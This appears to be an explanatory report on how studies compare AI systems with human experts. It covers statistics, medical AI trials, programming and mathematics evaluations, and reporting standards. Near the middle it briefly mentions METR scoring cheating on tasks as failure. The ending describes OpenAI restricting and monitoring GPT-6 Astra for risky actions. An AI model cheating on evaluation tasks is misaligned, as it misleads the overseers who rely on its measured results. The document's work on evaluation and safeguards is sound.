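√(0.87 × 0.13 / 337) ≈ 0.018

or 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 3.6 points, so the classifier's accuracy on all such patients could be anywhere from 83% to 91%. A quarter of the studies had 144 cases or fewer, which makes the interval at least 5.5 points either way. To halve the interval, a team needs four times as many cases.

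Sensitivity is even less certain, because it depends only on the patients who have the disease. If 44% of the 337 patients have it, as in the typical test set, that is 148 patients. A sensitivity of 87% would then have an interval of 5.4 points either way.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

Suppose the classifier and a radiologist read the same 337 X-rays. Only the cases that exactly one of them gets right affect the comparison. If the classifier alone is right on 31 and the radiologist alone on 38, the classifier is behind by 7 cases, or about 2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about −7 to +3 points. It includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, and many papers would report that the classifier performed as well as the radiologist. But the data are also compatible with a classifier that is about 7 points worse.

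To support a claim that the classifier is about as good, the team should test for non-inferiority. Before the study, it decides how much worse the classifier could be and still be acceptable, for example 5 points. It then checks whether the whole interval lies above −5. Here it doesn't, so the team has not shown non-inferiority. If the team had used ten times as many X-rays and found the same proportions, the verdict would be reversed on both counts:

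| X-rays | Difference | 95% interval | Significantly different? | Non-inferior with a 5-point margin? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 337 | −2 points | −7 to +3 | No | No |
| 3,370 | −2 points | −3.6 to −0.6 | Yes | Yes |

The larger study shows that the classifier is worse than the radiologist, but not by enough to matter. Whether 5 points is the right margin is a medical question rather than a statistical one. If the measure is sensitivity, a 5-point margin means accepting up to five more missed cases per hundred patients with the disease. That may be reasonable for a small pneumothorax that would heal by itself, but not for cancer. The team has to choose the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could choose one that the classifier happens to meet.

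Under Microsoft's definition of parity in translation, a team that hires fewer raters is more likely to achieve "parity", because it is less likely to find a significant difference. Hassan and colleagues did not exploit this, and collected at least 1,827 scores for each system. The main problems with their study were who the raters were and what text they saw.

AI benchmarks with few problems can also fail to detect large differences in performance. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that, on the hardest problems in the old version of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld. This 30-point gap was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the model was equally good at both sets.

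### Readers and cases are both samples

The interval from −7 to +3 allows for chance in the choice of X-rays but says nothing about other radiologists. If the team tests four radiologists and wants to make a claim about radiologists in general, it has to treat them as a sample too. The two kinds of uncertainty combine as follows:

total standard error = √(standard error from cases² + standard error from readers²)

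In this example, the standard error from the cases is about 2.5 points. With the variation assumed earlier, averaging four radiologists adds a standard error of 3 points. The combined standard error is about 3.9 points, which widens the interval from 5 points either way to nearly 8. Allowing for the fact that the variation was estimated from only four people would widen it further.

A common mistake is to treat every reading as independent. If four radiologists each read the same 337 X-rays, they produce 1,348 readings, and treating these as independent gives a confidence interval of plus or minus 1.8 points for an accuracy of 87%. That is half the width of the interval based on the 337 cases, even though there are no additional patients. The radiologists tend to find the same images difficult, so another radiologist's reading adds less information than another patient would. Similarly, running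 a model eight times on each of 40 problems is not equivalent to testing it on 320 problems.

The translation studies on both sides had this problem. Fifteen crowd workers scored each round of Microsoft's evaluation, and in three of the rounds nearly the same group scored the same sentences. Läubli and colleagues' result for whole documents is based on 200 judgements, but these came from four translators and 100 documents, each judged by two people. If the two had always agreed, there would have been only 100 independent judgements, and the preference for the human translations would not have been statistically significant. They surely didn't always agree, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than it appears from the published significance test.

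### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

A team that chooses the classifier's threshold after seeing the results can benefit from chance. Suppose 148 of the 337 X-rays show a pneumothorax, and five of these score just below the threshold the team had planned to use. By luck, no healthy X-ray scores in the same narrow range. If the team lowers the threshold to include those five, sensitivity rises by 5/148, or 3.4 percentage points, with no extra false alarms. With new patients, some healthy X-rays would fall into that range, so the lower threshold would also produce more false alarms.

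The radiologists don't get to see the answers and then reconsider how suspicious a faint line has to look before they flag it. A 3.4-point gain is also larger than the 2-point gap in the earlier example, so it could change which side scores higher.

Some teams instead set the threshold so that the classifier matches the radiologists' specificity on the test set, and then compare sensitivities. This makes the results easier to compare, but a hospital couldn't do the same with future patients, because it would have to set the threshold before knowing how many false alarms the classifier or the radiologists would raise. A team that wants to predict performance in a hospital should choose the threshold using separate data and report the test-set results at that threshold, even if another would have looked better.

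The same applies to any scoring rule that can change the result. METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so it did not pick the rule to get the 11.3-hour result. That figure may still be a poor estimate of what Sol can do.

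## What trials and reporting standards added

Randomised trials can show what happens to patients when doctors start using an AI system. Even a comparison study with excellent human comparators, representative cases and careful marking can't show this, because doctors may ignore the system's alerts, or trust it and look less carefully themselves. In a trial, researchers randomly assign patients to two groups, give the AI system to one group's doctors, and compare the patients' outcomes. With enough patients, the two groups will be much alike at the start, so a clear difference in outcomes is probably due to the system.

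For example, a junior doctor might detect 75 of 100 collapsed lungs on X-rays and a classifier 90, with independent errors. If she then works with the classifier, the total depends on how she uses it:

| How she works with the classifier | Collapsed lungs detected |
| --- | --- |
| Reads as carefully as before and acts on every alert | about 97 |
| Reads as carefully as before and acts on half of the alerts for cases she missed | about 86 |
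| Detects only 60 herself because she relies on the classifier, and acts on a quarter of the alerts for cases she missed | 69 |

The comparison study gives the same figures, 90 and 75, in all three rows. In the first row, the doctor and the AI together do better than either alone, and in the last they do worse than the doctor alone.

### The first two trials

The two published randomised trials that Nagendran and colleagues found had opposite results. In one, an AI system for childhood cataracts made diagnoses with 87% accuracy, compared with 99% for senior consultants. The American Academy of Ophthalmology had earlier reported that the system was as accurate as ophthalmologists.

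Nagendran and colleagues also report that the system had a specificity of 44% when recommending surgery or follow-up, compared with 100% for the consultants. If surgery counts as the positive answer, which seems likely, the system recommended an operation in more than half of the cases that needed only follow-up. Patients were still slightly more satisfied with the AI system, perhaps because it took 2.8 minutes instead of 8.5.

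This trial was still close to a comparison study, because it measured the accuracy of the system and the consultants separately. It could not show whether consultants would have done better with the system's help, or whether any child's vision improved.

The other trial tested a system that alerts doctors to polyps during a colonoscopy. Doctors used it for about half of the 1,058 patients. They found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in 29% of the patients examined with the system and 20% of the others. The doctors knew when the system was on, so some of the gain could have come from their trying harder.

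### More polyps, but perhaps not less cancer

The extra adenomas were mostly tiny. Doctors found 185 adenomas in the smallest category with the system and 102 without it. For larger ones, the counts were 77 and 58, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors also found more than twice as many hyperplastic polyps with the system, but these rarely become cancerous.

Doctors care about the adenoma detection rate because earlier research linked each additional percentage point to a 3% lower risk of cancer between examinations. If that link held here, a 9-point gain would reduce the risk by about 24% (1 − 0.97⁹). But the link comes from comparing doctors with high and low detection rates, and those with high rates probably find more of the dangerous adenomas too. A system that mainly detects additional tiny growths may not have the same effect.

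By 2025, 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 participants had tested computer-aided polyp detection during colonoscopy. A BMJ guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), found no direct evidence in these trials on how many people later developed cancer. The guideline panel therefore relied on a simulation of 100,000 people over ten years, which suggested little or no effect on cancer or deaths from it. The panel also expected patients to need more follow-up examinations, and it issued a weak recommendation against routine use. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against these systems because it was also unsure whether they prevent cancer.

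Using an AI system may also change how well doctors perform without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so the patients or the workload may also have changed. If AI use caused the decline, a human baseline measured after AI is introduced will be lower than one measured before, and the AI system will look better by comparison.

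### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest trial so far, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), included 105,934 Swedish women. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

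If about one mammogram in ten scored 10, this procedure would need 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial measured.

Radiologists can save work by missing cancers, so the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are breast cancers that screening did not find and that come to light before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, and Sánchez gives the detection rates from an earlier analysis:

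| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher than normal. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly showed non-inferiority. The two groups had about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore does not support AusDoc's headline, which claims that AI reduces interval cancers. Radiologists using AI found 29% more cancers at screening, but AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) wrongly states that the rate of breast cancer diagnosis fell by 12%.

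Part of the rise in sensitivity may come from overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% with AI. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 1.2 must be cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected for at least two years. Some would have become dangerous later, so those women benefit from early treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them raises sensitivity but exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

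MASAI is much stronger evidence than a comparison study. It enrolled ordinary participants in a screening programme, compared AI-supported screening with the programme's usual practice, and followed the women to see which cancers appeared. The trial shows that one radiologist with this AI system can safely replace two for most women, at least judging by interval cancers. It does not show that the system reads mammograms better than radiologists do, because radiologists read every mammogram in both groups.

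### Physicians with and without GPT-4

In trials of language models, the model alone has done better than physicians who could use it, a result few people expected. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) randomised 50 American physicians into two groups. Unlike the physicians in Microsoft's study, both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference work UpToDate. One group could also use GPT-4.

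Each physician had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed next steps. Graders scored all of these parts without knowing which group an answer came from.

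Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points better than the physicians without it, with a wide interval (2 to 30 points). If the physicians in the GPT-4 group had copied its answers, they might have scored about 92% too.

The physicians may have distrusted GPT-4 when it disagreed with them, but they also used it under different conditions from the researchers. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the full text of each case. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and more than a third of those in the GPT-4 group had used it at most once before. Goh and colleagues suggest training physicians to write better prompts or building good prompts into the software. They also warn against using the model without a physician,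 because people had already collected and summarised the information in the cases.

GPT-4 is now obsolete, and later trials have been more favourable. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomised 92 physicians deciding how to treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 set up to work with physicians. The physician and the model each assessed the case, and the model then explained where they agreed and disagreed. These physicians scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources. Both trials used the same generation of model as the first trial, so the task and the way physicians use the model seem to matter a good deal.

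Sánchez calls the trial by Goh and colleagues the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, overlooking this work and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026). Sánchez is right, though, that physicians can also rely on AI too much. In one trial in the review, a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI.

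### Members of the public with a chatbot

The gap was much larger when the users had no medical training. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine they had the symptoms in a written scenario. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants named the conditions they had considered and chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

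Chance decided whether a participant had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Their results show at which points the right answer got lost:

| Stage | At least one relevant condition |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 91–99% |
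| Model, in conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that the first message in 16 gave only part of the necessary information. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

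The rest of the loss occurred after the model mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, but only about a third were correct, and participants could not tell which. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, hardly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of identifying a relevant condition compared with people who used one, which implies that a little under half of those without a chatbot succeeded. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and most participants in each group chose wrongly. The models alone chose correctly 56% of the time.

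Neither exam questions nor simulated patients would have revealed the problem. For each model and scenario, Bean and colleagues compared the participants' results with the model's score on medical exam questions about the same topics, and found almost no correlation. When they had a language model play the patient instead, it got better results than the participants did, and its results correlated only weakly with theirs. Simulated conversations are popular because they cost little, but this finding is a serious warning against relying on them to predict how the public will fare.

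The participants were not ill. A real patient knows more about her symptoms than a short text can tell her and has more reason to keep asking questions, but she may also be frightened or confused. The models date from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions before it answers. Only another trial with real users can show whether it does so well enough to help the public.

### Written virology questions and laboratory work

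The same gap between a model's knowledge and its usefulness has also appeared in biology. In 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with web access got an average of 22% right on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 got 44% right and did better than 94% of the experts.

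Many people took this as a sign that AI could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. In February 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that tested this more directly. They assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was completing a sequence of laboratory tasks. About 5% of the group with language models did so, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant.

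The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Götting and colleagues compared models with experts at answering questions, while Hong and colleagues compared novices with and without models. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model and carry out the advice by hand, and the written test does not measure these skills.

Only four people out of 77 in one group and five out of 76 in the other succeeded, far too few for the trial to rule out a moderate benefit from the models. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 points in favour of the group with models, so the models could have nearly doubled the success rate. The group with models also had a somewhat higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and Hong and colleagues concluded that the models probably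 gave a modest benefit. Models have become more capable since the mid-2025 ones tested, and people are more used to working with them, so the result is not a reliable guide to the risk today.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

In 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran a randomised trial of AI assistance in programming. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task, rather than each developer, to either allow or forbid AI. This design needs fewer people because it compares each developer's work with AI to the same developer's work without it.

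Before they started, the developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). Even experts who had just done the work could not tell whether AI had made them faster or slower, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them deserve little trust.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute. The trial therefore did not show that AI slows programmers down in general, although many people cited it for that.

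METR began a second trial later in 2025 and described the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, developers from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the second set of figures unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided.

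Keeping back tasks that AI speeds up can hide a large benefit. If a developer has ten two-hour tasks and AI halves the time for five of them, it saves 25% of her total time. If she keeps four of those five out of the trial, AI saves only 8% on the remaining six. The trial then measures AI's effect on tasks that differ from her usual work, just as a hospital archive without the difficult patients differs from usual practice. METR believes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but that its trial can't show by how much.

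Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients refuse to be randomised because they already believe that a treatment works. The problem is likely to get worse in studies of AI, because once most professionals use AI every day, researchers will struggle to find people willing to work without it, and those they find may not be typical.

### Reporting guidelines in medicine

Readers can only judge a trial or a comparison study if the paper describes it properly. Medical researchers have long had checklists for this, such as CONSORT for randomised trials. Since 2020, groups of researchers and journal editors have published versions for AI:

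| Guideline | Type of study | Examples of what researchers should report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials | The version of the AI system, how people used its output, and its errors |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale use with real patients | How the system fitted into the clinic's work, and how users responded to it |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development and testing of prediction models | Where the data came from, and how well the model works for different groups of patients |
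| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | How the researchers chose the test data and established the correct answers |

DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies of how people use a system. These studies can find problems before researchers spend years on a large trial. In the Thai eye clinics, for example, the system rejected a fifth of the nurses' images.

In 2024, Alexander Martindale and colleagues checked 65 randomised trials of AI against CONSORT-AI. The typical trial reported 90% of the items, but researchers mentioned using the guideline in only ten of the trials. Reporting was also fairly good before CONSORT-AI existed. Nagendran and colleagues had checked the cataract and colonoscopy trials against the general CONSORT checklist, and the two papers met 84% and 81% of the items. Because the checklists differ and there were only two earlier trials, these figures can't show that the new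 guideline improved reporting.

A high average can also hide important gaps in reporting. Martindale and colleagues found that trials often failed to state which version of the AI system they tested, or whether others could access it. Without this information, a hospital cannot know whether the product on sale is the one tested in the trial.

Reporting in comparison studies needed much more improvement. Nagendran and colleagues checked 81 of these studies against 29 items from the original TRIPOD checklist. For 12 of the items, fewer than half of the studies complied. It is too early to know whether TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI have changed this, but the original checklist had been available since 2015, so publishing a checklist is not enough to ensure compliance. Journals can require a completed checklist before they accept a paper, but many do not.

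### STREAM and the reports of AI developers

Developers of frontier AI systems mostly publish their results in model reports, also called system cards, without a journal editor or independent reviewers. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these reports after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, companies and other organisations. It covers tests of whether a model has dangerous knowledge of chemistry or biology, but most of the standard's questions would suit a test in any field.

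A developer that compares its model with people should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how it recruited them. It should give their scores and explain how their test differed from the model's. It should also describe their working conditions, such as how much time they had, what resources they could use and how they were paid. These details would let readers find most of the faults that the medical reviews found in human baselines.

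A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison. This exception is sensible because it may be impossible to recruit enough experts for a test of knowledge that hardly anyone has, and readers can still judge the explanation.

A full description of a test could help someone build a weapon, a problem medical journals rarely face. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving the hazardous details out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publishing a statement from that body.

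STREAM covers only how well a developer reports a test, and a well-described baseline can still be a poor one. Microsoft's paper on MAI-DxO, for example, disclosed restrictions on its physicians that made the comparison unfair to them. Readers can therefore see the problem, and the paper would get credit under STREAM for the disclosure.

Outsiders can also use STREAM to score a model report, but McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented report. Nobody seems to have published a count for frontier AI yet like the one Martindale and colleagues made for medical trials. Until someone does, readers have to check for themselves whether a developer has described its human comparators. STREAM is also voluntary, and a company can publish its own report without an editor's approval, whereas a medical journal can refuse a paper that leaves out half the checklist.

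## Where the medical lessons apply less well

Nagendran and colleagues limit their conclusions to deep learning for diagnostic imaging. They warn that the findings may not hold for other medical AI, such as a program that predicts deaths from health records, and say they cannot tell whether papers on other kinds of AI have similar problems. The systems they reviewed took an image and returned a likelihood or a category, whereas a frontier AI system can write a proof, repair a program or run an experiment.

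The percentages in the reviews therefore don't apply to other fields. We can't infer from the high risk of bias in 58 of 81 imaging studies how many programming or mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. But a fault found in medical studies can also occur in another field if the comparison is designed the same way. For example, an average of four experts is an imprecise human baseline whether the experts read X-rays or contracts.

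| Fault in the imaging studies | Does it affect tests of frontier AI? |
| --- | --- |
| Few or unsuitable human comparators | Yes, in any comparison with people |
| Errors in the reference standard | Yes, unless a computer can fully check each answer |
| Too few cases | Yes, if the claim is about how often the system succeeds |
| Far more disease than in practice | Mainly in detection tasks, such as searching code for security flaws |
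| Threshold chosen after seeing the results | Only if someone has to convert a likelihood into a yes or no |
| Development and test data from one hospital | In another form, because a model may have seen the test questions on the web |

Poor descriptions of the human comparators also occur outside medicine. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) covers comparisons between people and machine learning in general. Cowley and colleagues complain that researchers may not report how many people they tested or how much expertise those people had.

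Frontier AI also brings problems that the imaging reviews had no reason to consider, because image classifiers don't take written prompts or search the web. A badly worded prompt can lower a frontier model's score, and a model with web access may find the test answers online.

### Studies that outlast the model

AI models change much faster than researchers can recruit experts and run a trial. Nagendran and colleagues estimated that a prospective study takes at least one to two years. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of capabilities for about a year, but after another model overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. An 18-month study would last about 11 times as long as that.

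The seven-week figure overstates how quickly results go out of date, because companies can overtake each other by tiny margins. METR's long-run trend is a better guide. If time horizons double every seven months, the best model at the end of an 18-month study can handle tasks about six times as long as the best model at the start.

Expert opinion doesn't reliably fill the gap. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel from 20 November to 20 December 2025 about the best score AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33% by the time the institute published the results, and the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.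 In its earlier research, experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

The evidence from LiveCodeBench Pro is weaker than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a note below the article. At the time of the survey, the four leading models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's long-run success rate runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts were wrong about the score, but luck may explain part of their error.

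Rapid AI progress is a good reason not to wait for a two-year trial before making any claims, but it doesn't excuse a weak human baseline. A team can collect the human results once and then test every new model on the same tasks within days. The human results stay useful for longer than the model results because people's unaided abilities change slowly, though the tasks may eventually leak into training data or become too easy.

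Negative results also go out of date faster than positive ones. The successor to a model that failed a test in 2025 may pass it, whereas the successor to a model that beat experts in a sound comparison would probably beat them too. A claim that AI can't do something should therefore name the model and the date.

### When one success is enough

Some claims need no human comparators. An existence claim is that a system has done something at least once, while a rate claim is about how often it succeeds. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose models had found a counterexample to a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős, according to *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026). Erdős believed that, for *n* points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than *n*. A valid counterexample refutes the conjecture whether or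 not any mathematician could have found it, and people have now verified a shorter version.

When the task is to prove a theorem, one success is enough, because nobody finds a valid proof by guessing. Correctly flagging one collapsed lung is almost no evidence that a classifier works, since a coin toss would flag it half the time, so medical reviewers were right to demand many cases.

The proof checker Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that it is new or important, so a verified proof may support a weaker claim than people think. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and another AI system, Aristotle, translated them into Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that one of these problems, number 397, had appeared in a 2012 test to select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others were open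 but minor, and known methods were enough to solve them.

A claimed success rate must also account for failures. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI screened 700 conjectures labelled "open" in Thomas Bloom's database of Erdős problems and human experts evaluated the results. The experts classified 13 as solved, but solutions to eight of these were already in the literature. The other five, 0.7% of the 700, appear to be new. Epoch AI's test on 68 harder problems also has a known denominator. AutoMath, the program behind *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37*, searches for open problems on its own and keeps a registry of those it has attempted. If more developers kept and published such registries, readers could calculate success rates themselves.

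A low rate matters less when failures are cheap. If a program breaks into a computer on 0.5% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A mathematician with a proof checker can tolerate many failed proofs from an AI, because the checker rejects them. A hospital can't filter out wrong diagnoses this way, since it usually doesn't know which ones are wrong until a patient has suffered, so it needs a good success rate. Someone defending a computer network has to worry about even one successful attack.

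It is much harder to show that a system cannot do something. A model that fails 100 independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 3%. It might also do better with another prompt or harness.

### Abilities that a test fails to reveal

The medical reviewers mostly worried that comparisons made AI look better than it is, but comparisons can also make it look worse. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), borrows psychology's distinction between competence, which is what a creature knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers show them an object that seems to float, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

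Removing an obstacle can also help show that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn language and not just the means to express it.

Firestone describes three ways to apply this idea to comparisons with machines, and an experiment for each:

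| Method | Experiment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give the machine human limits | Researchers passed images through a model of the human retina before a network processed them, then altered a cat until the network called it a dog | The altered cat also looked like a dog to people who saw it briefly |
| Give people the machine's limits | People labelled seemingly meaningless patterns using only labels available to the network | They agreed with the network more often than chance would predict |
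| Adapt the task to each side | Researchers found the smallest recognisable image fragments separately for people and for networks | Accuracy dropped sharply for both when the fragments got smaller, whereas earlier work had found this only in people |

These experiments used image-recognition networks that are now old, but language models can be at a similar disadvantage. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a 2022 study in which Lakretz and colleagues compared people and language models on nested sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", where "are" has to agree with the distant word "keys". People handled difficult sentences of this type better than the models did, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no explanation of the task.

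In 2023 Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, to match the help people had received. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had seen. Newer models would presumably find such sentences easy, but harder tests can also give people help that models don't get.

It isn't always obvious which kinds of help are fair. In one kind of puzzle, a model sees how one string of letters changes and has to change another in the same way. Language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles but did worse when researchers scrambled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models did unreliably without a tool such as a Python interpreter.

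Millière and Rathkopf would discount a difficulty that lowers performance but is conceptually separate from the ability in question. By that rule, the model should get the tool if the claim is about analogies, but not if the claim is that it can solve the puzzles unaided.

People's scores can also seem better than they are. According to *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, critics examine AI performance sceptically but rarely apply the same scepticism to the human performance they compare it with. The paper uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. An example would be comparing a single model with the 100% score that hundreds of people achieved collectively on ARC-AGI-2.

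However, patients do not benefit from competence that a system does not show in use. A hospital needs to know how well the system works with the prompts and tools its staff will use, rather than how well it could work for its developers. Competence matters more when someone claims that AI cannot do something. They should first have tried good prompts, suitable tools and enough computing power.

An enthusiast could use the distinction to excuse every failure. To guard against this, researchers can say which obstacle caused the failure, remove it and run the test again, as they did with Nim. A failure that persists is better evidence of a real limit, though still not conclusive. Firestone cites nine networks that could hardly tell whether two shapes were the same, and argues that this difference from people was probably deep. The networks were feedforward, meaning that information passed through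 them in only one direction. But *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reported that, contrary to earlier suggestions, networks might not need feedback for visual reasoning tasks.

### When it is worse to miss an ability

A hospital that replaces its radiologists too early harms patients. A developer that wrongly concludes its model lacks a dangerous ability may release it without the necessary safeguards. With equally strong evidence of human-level performance, a hospital can therefore reasonably keep its radiologists while a developer adds safeguards.

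Let *p* be the probability that an AI system matches experts, in reading X-rays for the hospital and in breaking into computers for the developer. Assume that for both, the worse mistake costs nine times as much as the other one:

| Decision | Worse mistake | Act if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital replaces radiologists | Replacing them with an inferior system | p > 9(1 − p), so p > 90% |
| Developer adds safeguards | Leaving them out when the model is dangerous | 9p > 1 − p, so p > 10% |

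If *p* is 50%, the hospital should keep its radiologists and the developer should add the safeguards. In a non-inferiority trial, the burden of proof is on whoever says the AI system is good enough, but with a dangerous ability, it should be on whoever says the model doesn't have it. A small study with a wide confidence interval may satisfy neither burden, in which case the hospital should wait and the developer should add the safeguards.

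OpenAI acted on this principle in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy for dangerous capabilities, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

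OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. While still testing the model, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also restricted access to networks and tools, and monitored Astra for risky actions during training and testing.

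On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company had concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for this conclusion before acting, Astra would have been under weaker controls for another 25 days.

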